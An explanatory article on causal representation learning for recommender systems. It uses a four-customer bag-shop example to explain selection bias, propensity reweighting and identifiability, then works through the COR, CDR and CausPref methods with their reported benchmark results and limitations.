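# Causal representations for recommender systems under distribution shift and selection bias

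## Why recommenders fail on new data, and what a causal representation is

A recommender system ranks items, such as films, restaurants or clothes, for each of its users. Most such systems learn the ranking from a log of ratings, clicks and purchases. An earlier version of the system determined which items each user saw while that log was collected, and users' circumstances have changed by the time the new version serves them. Causal representation learning tries to address both problems. It describes users and items through hidden variables with separate causes, so that when one cause changes, the rest of the description stays usable. The field covers much more than recommenders, and its standard definition, from *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), is "the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations".

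### A table with most of its cells empty

Imagine a shop with four bags and four customers. Ana and Ben have low incomes; Chloe and Dev have high ones. The shop's old system mostly put cheap bags in front of Ana and Ben and expensive bags in front of Chloe and Dev. It left behind this log of star ratings:

| | Cheap red | Cheap blue | Expensive red | Expensive blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | | |
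| Ben | 3 | 5 | | |
| Chloe | | | 5 | 3 |
| Dev | | | | 5 |

Nine of the sixteen cells are blank, mostly because the customer never saw the bag. Real tables are far emptier. The Yelp restaurant data in *Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) cover 7,975 users and 74,722 places, and about seven of every ten thousand cells contain a record.

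Matrix factorisation is the classic way to fill in the blanks. As Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe it, each user $u$ gets a vector $p_u$ and each item $i$ a vector $q_i$, with perhaps 20 to 100 numbers in each. These numbers are latent variables: nobody records them, and the system infers them from the ratings. The predicted rating is an overall average $\mu$ plus the dot product of the two vectors (leaving out separate offsets for generous raters and well-liked items). Training looks for the vectors that minimise

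$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{recorded}} (r_{ui} - \mu - q_i^{\top} p_u)^2 + \lambda\,(\lVert q_i\rVert^2 + \lVert p_u\rVert^2),$$

where $r_{ui}$ is the recorded rating and the term with $\lambda$ penalises long vectors, to keep the model from memorising the few ratings it has.

In the shop, we can describe each customer with two numbers, one for their taste for expensive goods and one for their liking for red. Ana is (−1, 1), since she prefers cheap things and likes red. The cheap red bag is also (−1, 1), so with an average rating of 3, her predicted rating is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The expensive blue bag is (1, −1), which gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Suppose all four customers' tastes really do work this way.

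A worse model fits the log just as well. It has a baseline of 4 stars and gives each user and each bag a single number for colour: +1 for Ana, Chloe and the red bags, and −1 for Ben, Dev and the blue ones. Adding 4 to the product of the user's number and the bag's number matches all seven recorded ratings exactly, even though the model ignores price. Its vectors are also shorter, so the penalty, if anything, favours it. But its predictions are two stars too high on eight of the nine blank cells.

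*Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (Zhu, Ma and Li, 2023) gives a more extreme example, in which horror fans rate only horror films, romance fans rate only romances, and everyone gives five stars. A recommender that predicts five stars for every film fits this data perfectly but is useless because it can't rank one film above another.

The shop cares about the average error over all pairs of users and items, sometimes called the true risk, but training minimises the average error over recorded pairs. The two agree on average if the recorded pairs are a random sample of all pairs, which they usually are not. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) cites an older user survey that compared ratings of randomly chosen items with ratings of items people had picked themselves. People tended to pick what they liked, and were also more likely to rate things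 they found very good or very bad. Collecting more records in the same way does not close the gap between the two errors, because the new records have the same bias.

Evaluation on held-out records has the same flaw. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) shows how misleading it can be. The researchers used a model to fill in every missing cell in a set of film ratings, so that they had the right answers, and then revealed about 5% of the cells, high ratings more often than low ones. They scored two sets of predictions with deliberate errors. One set changed a number of true one-star ratings to fives, and the other changed an equal number of four-star ratings to fives, a much milder mistake. The true mean errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. Averaging over only the revealed cells gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions appear about sixteen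 times better.

### Four kinds of change

The blank cells are only one reason new data differs from a recommender's training data. Any such difference is a distribution shift, and four kinds are easy to confuse.

| Change | In the shop | Selection bias? |
|---|---|---|
| From logged items to all candidate items | Ana's records cover cheap bags, but the new system has to rank all four | Yes |
| In user features | Ana gets a raise, and her taste for expensive goods rises as it does for other people with that income | No |
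| In preferences | Ana's income stays put, but she goes off red | No |
| In item popularity | A singer carries the blue bag on television and everyone wants one for a month | No |

Selection bias is distortion that arises because the recorded pairs are not a random sample of all pairs. It can come from users, who choose what to rate, or from the system, which controls exposure (whether a user was shown an item). The term's meaning varies across papers. The broad definition above covers two problems that Chen and colleagues name separately. They use "selection bias" for users' choices about what to rate, and "exposure bias" for clicks and purchases, where a missing record may only mean that the user never saw the item.

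Popular items get more exposure, so popularity can cause selection bias in the log. A change in popularity after the log closes is a separate problem, which would make even a recommender trained on a perfectly random sample less accurate. Koren and colleagues included changes in both popularity and taste in their 2009 model. For example, a film comes back into fashion when one of its actors appears in a new one, and a fan of psychological thrillers becomes a fan of crime dramas a year later. They let item offsets and user vectors vary with time, which tracks these changes without explaining them.

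The distinction between changed features and changed preferences is also less clear than it looks in the table. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, write of "preference shifts", but they assume that only the distribution of recorded user features differs at deployment and that the rules leading from features to preferences stay fixed. That assumption covers Ana's raise, but not a case where she stops liking red for no recorded reason.

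Studies often use two scores, Recall@K and NDCG@K, to measure how much a shift worsens recommendations. Recall@K is the share of a user's liked items that appear in the top K recommendations. NDCG@K also gives more credit for placing them higher. Each liked item in the top K adds $1/\log_2(k+1)$, where $k$ is its rank, and the total is divided by the best total any ordering could reach, so the score is between 0 and 1. Suppose a user likes four items and two of them are in the top five. Recall@5 is 0.5 whatever their ranks, but NDCG@5 is 0.59 if they are at ranks 1 and 3, and 0.32 if they are at ranks 4 and 5.

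Wang, Lin and colleagues trained five existing recommenders and tested them both on data drawn like the training data (in-distribution, or IID) and on data that differ in some stated way (out-of-distribution, or OOD). On simulated users whose incomes were deliberately made to jump by a large amount between training and test, Recall@20 was between 0.36 and 0.37 for all five in-distribution and between 0.04 and 0.11 out-of-distribution. On Yelp, with real users who had moved to another state, Recall@50 fell from 0.140 to 0.037 for a neural recommender that uses only past behaviour, but only from 0.123 to 0.096 for a simpler model that takes the user's features as an input. The size of the drop therefore varies a great deal between models, and the in-distribution scores did not predict it.

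### Causal graphs, and changes that stay local

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the shop, income points to the taste for expensive goods. That taste and the liking for a colour point to the rating. Income also points to exposure, because the old system used it to decide which bags to show. Each variable is set by a mechanism, which Schölkopf and colleagues write as an assignment $X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$, where $f_i$ is a function, $\mathrm{PA}_i$ are the parents of $X_i$ in the graph, and $U_i$ is an independent noise term.

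Income is a confounder here, a variable that influences both what a user sees and how the user responds. Because of it, the three ratings of expensive bags in the log average 4.3 stars, whereas the average would have been 3 if the shop had shown both expensive bags to all four customers. Zhu and colleagues distinguish the rating an item gets when we observe that a user was exposed to it from the rating it would get if the system *made* the user exposed to it. Recommending an item is the second case. It is an intervention, written do(X = x), which sets a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

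Correlation alone is not enough to choose good recommendations, as an example from Schölkopf and colleagues shows. Because people who buy laptop rucksacks also tend to own laptops, a web shop suggests a laptop to someone looking for a rucksack. Each purchase provides the same amount of information about the other. But people want the rucksack because they own a laptop, so it only makes sense to suggest a rucksack to someone buying a laptop.

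Given a graph, the joint distribution of all the variables splits into one factor per mechanism:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

This is the causal factorisation. Probability theory permits plenty of others, since any ordering of the variables gives a valid product. The causal one earns its place when something changes. Suppose 20% of the shop's customers have high incomes, and that a taste for expensive goods is found in 80% of high earners and 10% of low earners. Then the local economy picks up and half the customers have high incomes. Here is what happens to the numbers in the causal order, from income to taste, and in the reverse order:

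| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *Causal order* | | |
| Share with high income | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Expensive taste among high earners | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expensive taste among low earners | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| *Reverse order* | | |
| Share with expensive taste | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| High income among those with the taste | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| High income among those without it | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Both versions describe the same customers equally well on either date, but between the dates only one number changes in the causal version, while all three change in the reverse version. A shop using the reverse version would have to estimate all three again. The table omits the liking for red because income has no arrow to it, so the distribution of that liking does not change under either ordering.

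Schölkopf and colleagues generalise this into the Sparse Mechanism Shift hypothesis, which proposes that small changes in a distribution tend to affect only a few factors of the causal factorisation. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) concludes that only part of a causal model needs adapting after a shift, while a non-causal model needs fine-tuning throughout.

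It is a hypothesis, hedged with "tend to" and "usually", and recommenders are a difficult setting for it. When the shop retrains on Ana's purchases after her raise, its rule for what to show her changes along with her income, and her next purchases depend on both. Chen and colleagues say this feedback loop intensifies biases over time. A causal factorisation also requires that somebody has already found the right variables. The shop may know its customers' incomes, but it does not know their tastes.

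### Reweighting the log instead

One large family of methods does without any of this. It keeps the ordinary user and item vectors and changes how much each record counts. The idea comes from survey sampling and medical statistics, and Schnabel and colleagues brought it to matrix factorisation. Let $P_{ui}$ be the propensity, the probability that the log contains the rating of item $i$ by user $u$, and let $\delta_{ui}$ be the model's error on that pair. With $U$ users and $I$ items, the inverse propensity estimate of the true risk is

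$$\hat R = \frac{1}{U \cdot I} \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{recorded}} \frac{\delta_{ui}}{P_{ui}}.$$

For example, in Ana's four cells, the colour-only model predicts the ratings of cheap bags correctly but is off by two stars on expensive ones. In this example, her rating of each cheap bag appears in the log with probability 0.8, and her rating of each expensive bag with probability 0.2.

| Cell | Squared error | Propensity | Weighted error, if recorded | Average contribution |
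|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap red | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheap blue | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Expensive red | 4 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 |
| Expensive blue | 4 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 |

The true mean squared error is 8/4 = 2. Over many customers like Ana, the plain average of recorded errors approaches 0.8, since most records come from the cheap bags. The weighted estimate averages exactly 2. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) explains that a cell enters the sum with probability $P_{ui}$ and is then weighted by $1/P_{ui}$, so the propensity cancels.

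The estimate is correct only on average. For Ana alone, it is 0 with probability 0.64 (no expensive bag in the log), 5 with probability 0.32 and 10 with probability 0.04, but never 2. Small propensities make these errors larger, and the method fails when a propensity is zero, because no weight can make up for a cell that is never recorded.

The weights must also be correct. If the shop uses 0.4 for the propensity that is really 0.2, its estimate settles at 1 instead of 2. The shop can estimate propensities only from the data it has recorded. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (Luo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) lists the method's two conditions. The first is that every pair has some chance of appearing, and the second is that no unrecorded variable affects both exposure and response. Only the first can be checked with data. A friend's tip that leads Ana both to find a bag and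 to like it would break the second condition.

Even so, the gains can be large. The reweighted factorisation of Schnabel and colleagues cut mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99 on ratings of randomly chosen songs.

Doubly robust estimation starts with a predicted error $\hat e$ for every cell and uses the propensity weights only to correct that prediction where a record exists. *Doubly Robust Joint Learning for Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random* (2019) applied this method to recommenders. The estimate is the average over all cells of $\hat e + o\,(e-\hat e)/\hat p$, where $e$ is the actual error, $\hat p$ is the estimated propensity, and $o$ is 1 for recorded cells and 0 for the rest. *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random* (2024) gives its bias as the absolute value of the average of $(\hat p-p)(e-\hat e)/\hat p$, where $p$ is the true propensity.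 The bias is therefore zero if either the predicted errors or the estimated propensities are accurate.

Both estimators correct the inference from logged items to all candidate items, but they don't address Ana's raise. Although good weights may well lead the shop to vectors that take price into account, they don't identify which part of Ana's vector should change when her income does.

### Disentangled, identifiable, causal

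With the right two coordinates, Ana's raise changes only one of them, moving her from (−1, 1) to (1, 1). Her favourite becomes the expensive red bag, and the shop can still use what it knew about her preference for red. Luo and colleagues describe the same pattern with a customer who used to buy red high heels and is now pregnant. In their example, a causal recommender stops suggesting heels but still suggests red clothes.

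A representation is called disentangled if it puts different sources of variation into different parts, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee one. We can replace every customer's pair (a, b) by (a + b, a − b), and every bag's pair by half of the same thing, without changing any dot product or predicted rating. Ana's pair is now (0, −2) before the raise and (2, 0) after it. Both numbers have changed, so there is no longer a colour coordinate to carry over. The length penalty doesn't prevent this, because we can use (a + b, a − b) divided by √2 for both customers and bags, which is a reflection and so preserves every length.

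More data would not solve this problem. Wang, Gong and colleagues prove this in general for recommenders that split preference into a stable part and a part that responds to circumstances. If any invertible linear map is applied to the representation and the final scoring step undoes it, the distribution of interactions stays the same, even when the map mixes the changeable part into the supposedly stable one. They call this preference entanglement. The missing property is identifiability. A representation is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, or up to harmless changes such as swapping two coordinates or rescaling one. Identifiability has been proved for restricted models, and the proofs depend heavily on the restrictions.

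A disentangled representation is not necessarily causal. Much work on disentanglement looks for statistically independent factors, and Schölkopf and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming a causal graph with no arrows between the factors. In their example of a table setting, forks and knives tend to appear together, yet a good representation would treat them as two things. In the shop, a higher income might raise both the taste for expensive goods and the taste for famous brands. Those tastes would be correlated across customers, and a method that requires independent coordinates would have to blend them, even though a scandal at a famous brand would change only the taste for famous brands.

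A disentangled representation can also leave out a causal link that matters, such as the effect of income on what users choose. MacridVAE, one of the recommenders that Wang, Lin and colleagues tested, learns disentangled user representations from past interactions and ignores user features. The researchers picked out 477 simulated low-income users whose incomes then rose sharply. High-priced goods went from 22% to 77% of the items these users chose, but stayed at 12% of the items MacridVAE recommended to them.

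## Treating a change in the user as an intervention

MacridVAE was not given the users' incomes, but supplying them to a recommender only partly solves the problem. Wang, Lin and colleagues gave the same simulated users' new incomes to a factorisation machine, a relative of matrix factorisation that also takes user features. High-priced goods rose from 11% to 47% of its recommendations, still well below the 77% they made up of those users' new choices. The model had the new incomes as input, but it still used vectors learned from the old purchases. Retraining would eventually correct those vectors, but the shop would first have to collect new purchases and would keep recommending the wrong things in the meantime.

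COR (Causal OOD Recommendation) is designed for this situation. It treats the raise as an intervention on one variable in a causal graph and uses the graph to determine which parts of the old record are still reliable. Its share of high-priced goods went from 10% to 81%.

### The graph behind COR

| Variable | What it stands for | Direct causes | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E_1$ | Recorded user features, such as age | None | Income |
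| $E_2$ | Unrecorded features, such as a tendency to follow the crowd | None | Whatever makes Ana like red |
| $Z_1$ | Preferences that recorded features affect | $E_1$, $E_2$ | Taste for expensive goods |
| $Z_2$ | Preferences that they don't affect | $E_2$ | Liking for red |
| $D$ | Interactions, such as clicks or purchases | $Z_1$, $Z_2$ | Bags bought |

The causal factorisation is

$$p(e_1)\,p(e_2)\,p(z_1\mid e_1,e_2)\,p(z_2\mid e_2)\,p(d\mid z_1,z_2).$$

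A raise is the intervention do($E_1 = e_1'$). It replaces the first factor and leaves the other four unchanged, so the shop needs the distribution of $D$ given do($E_1 = e_1'$) and $E_2$. Because nothing in the graph points into $E_1$, setting a customer's income from outside gives the same distribution as observing a customer who has that income. COR can therefore estimate the effect of a raise by comparing richer customers with poorer ones.

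This is convenient, but the graph is most likely to be wrong here because it allows no common cause of income and the unrecorded features. Suppose education raises people's incomes and separately gives them a taste for designer bags. COR would attribute education's effect on taste to income, and so overestimate how much a raise changes Ana's taste, since the raise doesn't make her better educated. The graph also has no node for exposure, so if high earners bought expensive bags partly because they saw little else, COR would attribute all of those purchases to taste.

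*GenCAR* (2026), a much later method, also represents a shift as an intervention on an environment variable that leaves the user's stable preference unchanged.

### The model and its training bound

COR turns the graph into a recipe for generating a user's history:

$$
\begin{aligned}
e_2 &\sim \mathcal N(0, I_K)\\
z_1 &\sim \mathcal N\big(\mu_{\theta_1}(e_1,e_2),\ \mathrm{diag}\,\sigma^2_{\theta_1}(e_1,e_2)\big)\\
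z_2 &\sim \mathcal N\big(\mu_{\theta_2}(e_2),\ \mathrm{diag}\,\sigma^2_{\theta_2}(e_2)\big)\\
d &\sim \mathrm{Mult}\big(N,\ \pi(f_{\theta_3}(z_1,z_2))\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The unrecorded features are $K$ numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. Neural networks turn these features and $e_1$ into the means and variances of the preferences. A final network, $f_{\theta_3}$, gives every item a score, and the softmax function $\pi$ converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The history $d$ is a row of zeros and ones, with one entry per item, and the model treats its $N$ ones as $N$ draws from those probabilities.

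Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded histories most probable given the recorded features:

$$\log p(d\mid e_1) = \log \int p(d\mid e_1,e_2)\,p(e_2)\,de_2.$$

The integral runs over everything the unrecorded features might be, and nobody can compute it exactly. COR gets around this with a variational autoencoder. A second network, the encoder, looks at a user's history and features and outputs a normal distribution $q(e_2\mid d,e_1)$ over plausible values of $e_2$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the integral turns it into an average over the encoder's guesses:

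$$
\begin{aligned}
\log p(d\mid e_1) &= \log \mathbb E_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(d\mid e_1,e_2)\,p(e_2)}{q(e_2\mid d,e_1)}\right]\\
&\ge \mathbb E_{q}\!\left[\log\frac{p(d\mid e_1,e_2)\,p(e_2)}{q(e_2\mid d,e_1)}\right]\\
&= \mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(d\mid e_1,e_2)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(e_2\mid d,e_1)\,\|\,p(e_2)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line follows from Jensen's inequality, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. The bound is below the true value by exactly the divergence between the encoder's estimate and the correct distribution of $e_2$ given $d$ and $e_1$, so a more accurate encoder gives a tighter bound.

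The two terms trade off against each other. The first measures how well the model reconstructs the history and equals, up to a constant, $\sum_i d_i \log \pi_i$. If Ana's history holds only the cheap red bag, this is −0.69 when the model gives that bag probability 0.5, and −0.11 when it gives it 0.9. The second term penalizes any departure from the standard normal distribution. With a single hidden number, the penalty for a guess with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 − ln 0.25) ≈ 0.82. So the encoder should only store something about Ana if it helps predict what she buys.

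In practice COR multiplies the penalty by a factor β, chosen between 0.1 and 1. A β below 1 weakens the penalty, and the expression may then no longer be a lower bound. In the code that Wang and colleagues released, the example command for Meituan, one of the test datasets, sets β to 0.1 and gives $e_2$ 1,000 dimensions, which lets the encoder store a lot of information in $e_2$. COR should also average the predictions over many sampled pairs of $z_1$ and $z_2$, but as a shortcut it averages the sampled vectors first and makes one prediction from the result.

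This bound does not require $Z_1$ to hold only the taste for expensive goods. The network for $z_1$ receives $e_2$ as well as income, so training could also put Ana's liking for red in $Z_1$ and reconstruct her purchases just as well. Wang, Gong and colleagues prove this non-uniqueness more generally. It matters here because COR's next step deliberately discards the personal information in $Z_1$.

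### Working out what Ana wants now

Simply encoding Ana's old history with her new income, then decoding the result, could give the wrong recommendation, because a high earner who buys cheap bags looks thrifty. The encoder would represent this apparent thrift in $e_2$, which feeds $Z_1$. If that made her price taste −0.2, the dot products would be 1.2 for the cheap red bag and 0.8 for the expensive one, and the shop would keep recommending the cheap bag.

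COR runs the encoder twice instead:

1. It gives the encoder the real history $d$ and the new features $e_1'$, and draws $e_2$.
2. It computes $z_2$ from $e_2$. Ana bought a red bag, so her liking for red comes out at +1.
3. It gives the encoder an empty history and the new features, draws a fresh $e_2'$, and computes $z_1'$ from $e_1'$ and $e_2'$. Ana gets the price taste the model expects of a high earner it knows nothing else about, +1.
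4. It combines $z_1'$ with $z_2$ and ranks the items. At (1, 1), the expensive red bag scores 2 and the cheap red bag 0.

The researchers call this counterfactual inference and map it onto the three stages in Judea Pearl's textbook account: abduction (step 2), action (step 3) and prediction (step 4). They write the emptied history as do($D = 0$). The label fits loosely, because the arrows in COR's graph run from preferences to interactions, so forcing $D$ to zero could not alter $Z_1$. Step 3 instead changes the input to the encoder, which infers causes from interactions.

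Step 1 is also odd because abduction should use the evidence as it stood, which for Ana means her old purchases and *old* income. COR instead pairs her old purchases with her new income. Step 3 was designed to avoid this misleading combination, but its use in step 1 can still make $Z_2$ wrongly represent Ana as thrifty. Using $e_1$ in step 1 looks like an easy fix, but the published ablations don't include it.

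Emptying the history also discards information that may still be useful. If Ana was always more careful with money than other low earners, she will probably be more careful than other high earners, but COR can't use that once her history is gone. The COR paper suggests keeping the most recent interactions instead of none, but leaves this for future work.

Once Ana has bought a few things on her new income, COR can adapt by reusing $Z_2$ and fine-tuning the networks only to update $Z_1$, which should take less data than relearning everything about her. The researchers tested this by releasing up to 30% of the post-change training data. COR did better than the other models with fewer new interactions, most clearly on the two real datasets. The gap shrank as more data came in, so the benefit is largest soon after a change.

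### Income, weekends and moving house

The first of the three test sets is synthetic, with 1,000 users and 1,000 items. The items are shoes or phones with a brand and a high or low price. Each user has one recorded feature, income, and ten unrecorded ones. The researchers drew incomes from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, generated purchases, then redrew every income with mean +1 and generated purchases again. They drew the unrecorded features independently of income and had every user respond to every item. COR's graph is therefore correct for this data, because there is no selective exposure and no common cause, such as education, that affects both income and the unrecorded features.

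Meituan is a food-recommendation dataset with 2,145 users and 7,189 items. The changing feature is a user's average spending level, which differs between weekdays (11,400 interactions) and weekends (6,944). In the Yelp data, the changing feature is the location of users who moved, for example from Florida to Michigan. The researchers trained and tuned all models using only data from before the change.

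| Recall | Synthetic IID (@20) | Synthetic OOD (@20) | Meituan IID (@50) | Meituan OOD (@50) | Yelp IID (@50) | Yelp OOD (@50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorisation machine | 0.367 | 0.107 | 0.085 | 0.012 | 0.123 | 0.096 |
| Neural factorisation machine | 0.363 | 0.076 | 0.083 | 0.023 | 0.122 | 0.083 |
| MultiVAE | 0.369 | 0.041 | 0.105 | 0.024 | 0.140 | 0.037 |
| MacridVAE | 0.357 | 0.039 | 0.116 | 0.022 | 0.153 | 0.041 |
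| MacridVAE + factorisation machine | 0.365 | 0.084 | 0.122 | 0.023 | 0.154 | 0.041 |
| COR | 0.363 | 0.144 | 0.116 | 0.037 | 0.154 | 0.142 |

COR beats the best alternative by 34%, 55% and 47% on the three shifted tests, and is little or no worse on the unshifted ones. When the users change, its recall still falls by about 60% on the synthetic data and 68% on Meituan.

The Meituan result deserves some caution. The test used a tenth of the weekend interactions, about 690, so an improvement of 1.3 percentage points is roughly nine extra hits. The published results give no error ranges.

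On Yelp, COR's recall hardly falls, perhaps because people who move to Michigan start eating at restaurants there. A model that takes location as an input can learn which restaurants go with which state, whereas MultiVAE, which uses only past behaviour, keeps recommending places in Florida. This would also explain why the plain factorisation machine does so much better here than either of the more sophisticated autoencoders. The effect is useful, but it concerns which restaurants people can reach and is little evidence of whether COR has learned their tastes. Newer methods have been compared on the same datasets.

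### Where COR's gains come from

For the synthetic data, the researchers had written the rules linking income to particular preferences, and they gave COR the resulting fine-grained graph as extra information. In this version, each number in $z_1$ represents one preference, such as price or brand, and the model computes that number only from the features that affect the preference. The researchers then removed the graph and the emptied history in turn.

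| Synthetic data, after the income change | Recall@10 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| COR | 0.0767 | 0.0804 |
| COR with the real history instead of an empty one | 0.0401 | 0.0416 |
| COR without the fine-grained graph | 0.0587 | 0.0687 |
| Factorisation machine | 0.0572 | 0.0604 |

Without the graph, COR's lead over the factorisation machine in Recall@10 drops from 0.0195 to 0.0015. The graph accounts for about nine-tenths of the lead by recall and about six-tenths by NDCG. The researchers correctly point out that COR still outperforms the factorisation machine without the graph, so the improvement isn't due only to the graph. But the remaining lead in recall is very small, and a real shop would not have the true graph.

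The graph isn't enough by itself either. When COR infers $Z_1$ from the real history, it scores 0.0401, well below a factorisation machine with no causal model. On this dataset, COR needs to correctly model which preferences income affects and discard old evidence about them.

The results on real data are quite different. On Yelp, emptying the history raises Recall@50 only from 0.1383 to 0.1416, about 2%. On Meituan it raises Recall@50 from 0.0294 to 0.0368, or 25%, but raises Recall@100 by only 6%. A plausible explanation is data density, since a synthetic user has over a hundred training purchases made on the old income, enough to outweigh the new one, while the real users have far fewer.

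Nobody has a fine-grained graph for Yelp, so the version that scores 0.1383 lacks both components that mattered on the synthetic data. It still beats the factorisation machine by 43%. The gain could come from the flexible autoencoder that receives the user's current location, from the split between $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, or both. The comparison doesn't separate these two because it lacks an ordinary autoencoder with user features and no split. MultiVAE and MacridVAE don't use user features, and the combined model only blends the final scores of MacridVAE and a factorisation machine. The Yelp gain may therefore have little to do with the causal structure.

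COR also can't respond to unrecorded changes. If Ana stops liking red, $E_1$ stays the same, and COR preserves her old liking for red in $Z_2$. The researchers leave changes in unrecorded features, such as mood, to later work.

### CDR: changes nobody recorded

The next year, an overlapping team took up that problem in *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023). Their method, CDR, detects changes in preferences from the order of a user's purchases instead of from recorded features. It divides each user's history into $T$ periods with equal numbers of interactions and treats each period as an environment. It assumes that preferences are constant within a period but can change between periods because of unrecorded causes $E_t$, such as a pregnancy or a major news event. In the causal graph, arrows run from $E_t$ and the previous preferences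 $Z_{t-1}$ to the current preferences $Z_t$, and from $Z_t$ to the interactions $X_t$.

Training works much as in COR. An encoder guesses $e_t$ from the purchases in period $t$, a network updates $z_{t-1}$ to $z_t$, and the bound adds up one reconstruction term and one KL term per period. The new part is the step from preferences to items:

$$f(z_t) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} W_x[:,c] \odot f_\gamma\big(W_z[:,c]\odot z_t\big),$$

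where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The matrix $W_z$ sorts the numbers in $z_t$ into $C$ groups, and $W_x$ sorts the items into the same groups. If one group holds baby goods and another seafood, a pregnancy can change the scores for prams without disturbing those for prawns. One penalty counts the non-zero entries in both matrices to keep the connections sparse. A second penalises differences between the periods' gradients (the directions in which each period's data push the parameters), so that training doesn't favour one period at the expense of the rest.

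The researchers trained on the first 80% of each user's interactions and tested on the last 10%, using Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews of books and electronics.

| Recall@10 | Yelp | Books | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| COR, without user features | 0.0411 | 0.0400 | 0.0428 |
| MacridVAE | 0.0442 | 0.0409 | 0.0424 |
| ACVAE, a sequential recommender | 0.0439 | 0.0563 | 0.0510 |
| **CDR** | **0.0528** | **0.0721** | **0.0647** |
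| CDR with an added arrow from $E_{t-1}$ to $E_t$ | 0.0450 | 0.0584 | 0.0549 |
| CDR with an added arrow from $X_{t-1}$ to $Z_t$ | 0.0458 | 0.0572 | 0.0553 |
| CDR, forecasting the next period's preferences | 0.0470 | 0.0550 | 0.0613 |
| CDR, averaging predictions over all periods | 0.0429 | 0.0288 | 0.0476 |

CDR improves on the best of eleven alternatives by 19% to 28%. COR's scores are not very informative in this comparison, because it was designed around features that were unavailable here. CDR also keeps its lead among users whose purchases changed most between training and test, for whom the best alternatives usually perform worse.

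Wang and colleagues think both of the arrows added in the lower half of the table may well exist. Pregnancy in one period tends to mean a child in a later one, and what people buy can shape what they come to like. Yet adding either arrow made the predictions worse, perhaps because the larger model overfits. A higher recall therefore can't be evidence that a graph is more accurate.

CDR gets its best results by assuming that the latest preferences will continue, so it doesn't really predict change either. When it instead tries to forecast the next cause by averaging the past ones, it does worse on all three datasets. CDR can follow a shift that has already shown up in purchases, but it can't handle a sudden one that happens after the last period. For example, it can't use the news that Ana got a raise this morning unless someone adds her income as an input.

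The groups are also hard to interpret. Recall was highest with only two groups, although a bookshop has more than two kinds of books. The paper acknowledges that recovering category-level preferences from interactions alone is difficult. Removing the two matrices lowered CDR's scores but left it ahead of the best alternatives, so a good part of its advantage comes from dividing the history into periods.

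### CausPref: learning the graph

COR's fine-grained graph had to come from an expert. CausPref, also from 2022, tries to learn one from data. It uses recorded features of users, such as spending habits, and of items, such as a restaurant's type and rating. It assumes that the chance of a user with given features liking an item with given features stays fixed, even when the mix of users and items changes. It then learns to predict the features of an item that a given kind of user would like.

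The graph is a matrix $A$ whose entry $A_{jk}$ gives the strength of the arrow from feature $j$ to feature $k$. Causal graphs can't contain loops, and searching through all the loop-free graphs one at a time would take far too long. CausPref therefore borrows a smooth test for loops. For $m$ features, it pushes the quantity

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(e^{A\circ A}\big) - m$$

towards zero, where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The matrix exponential adds up the strengths of paths of every length, and the trace keeps only those that return to their starting point. With two features and arrows of strength $a$ and $b$ in opposite directions, the expression is $2\cosh(ab) - 2$, which is zero only if one of the arrows is missing. Further penalties keep the arrows few and enforce two rules specific to recommenders: arrows may run from user features to item features but never back, and every item feature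 must have at least one cause.

CausPref also changes how negative examples are chosen for training. These examples are needed because a purchase log doesn't record dislikes. The method draws some random items and gives priority to those least like its prediction of what the user would want.

Its developers tested it on a dining-out dataset with over 100,000 customers and as many restaurants. In one test they trained on one city and tested on another. In the other two they sorted the data into two types by user or item features, and changed the ratio of the types from 8:2 to 2:8. These are the results for the linear versions, which did best:

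| Recall@20 | New city | Different mix of users | Different mix of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base recommender | 0.490 | 0.415 | 0.355 |
| CausPref without the graph penalties | 0.489 | 0.419 | 0.361 |
| CausPref without the two rules | 0.487 | 0.420 | 0.369 |
| CausPref | 0.548 | 0.476 | 0.463 |

Learning a graph without the two rules was barely better than learning no graph, and nearly all of the improvement came when the developers imposed the rules by hand. The rules also fix the direction of every arrow between users and items, so the only thing left to learn about those arrows is which user features affect which item features. One learned graph is at least sensible. In it, a customer's spending on dining out affects the type of restaurant, but spending on hotels and travel, which is only correlated with dining spending, does not.

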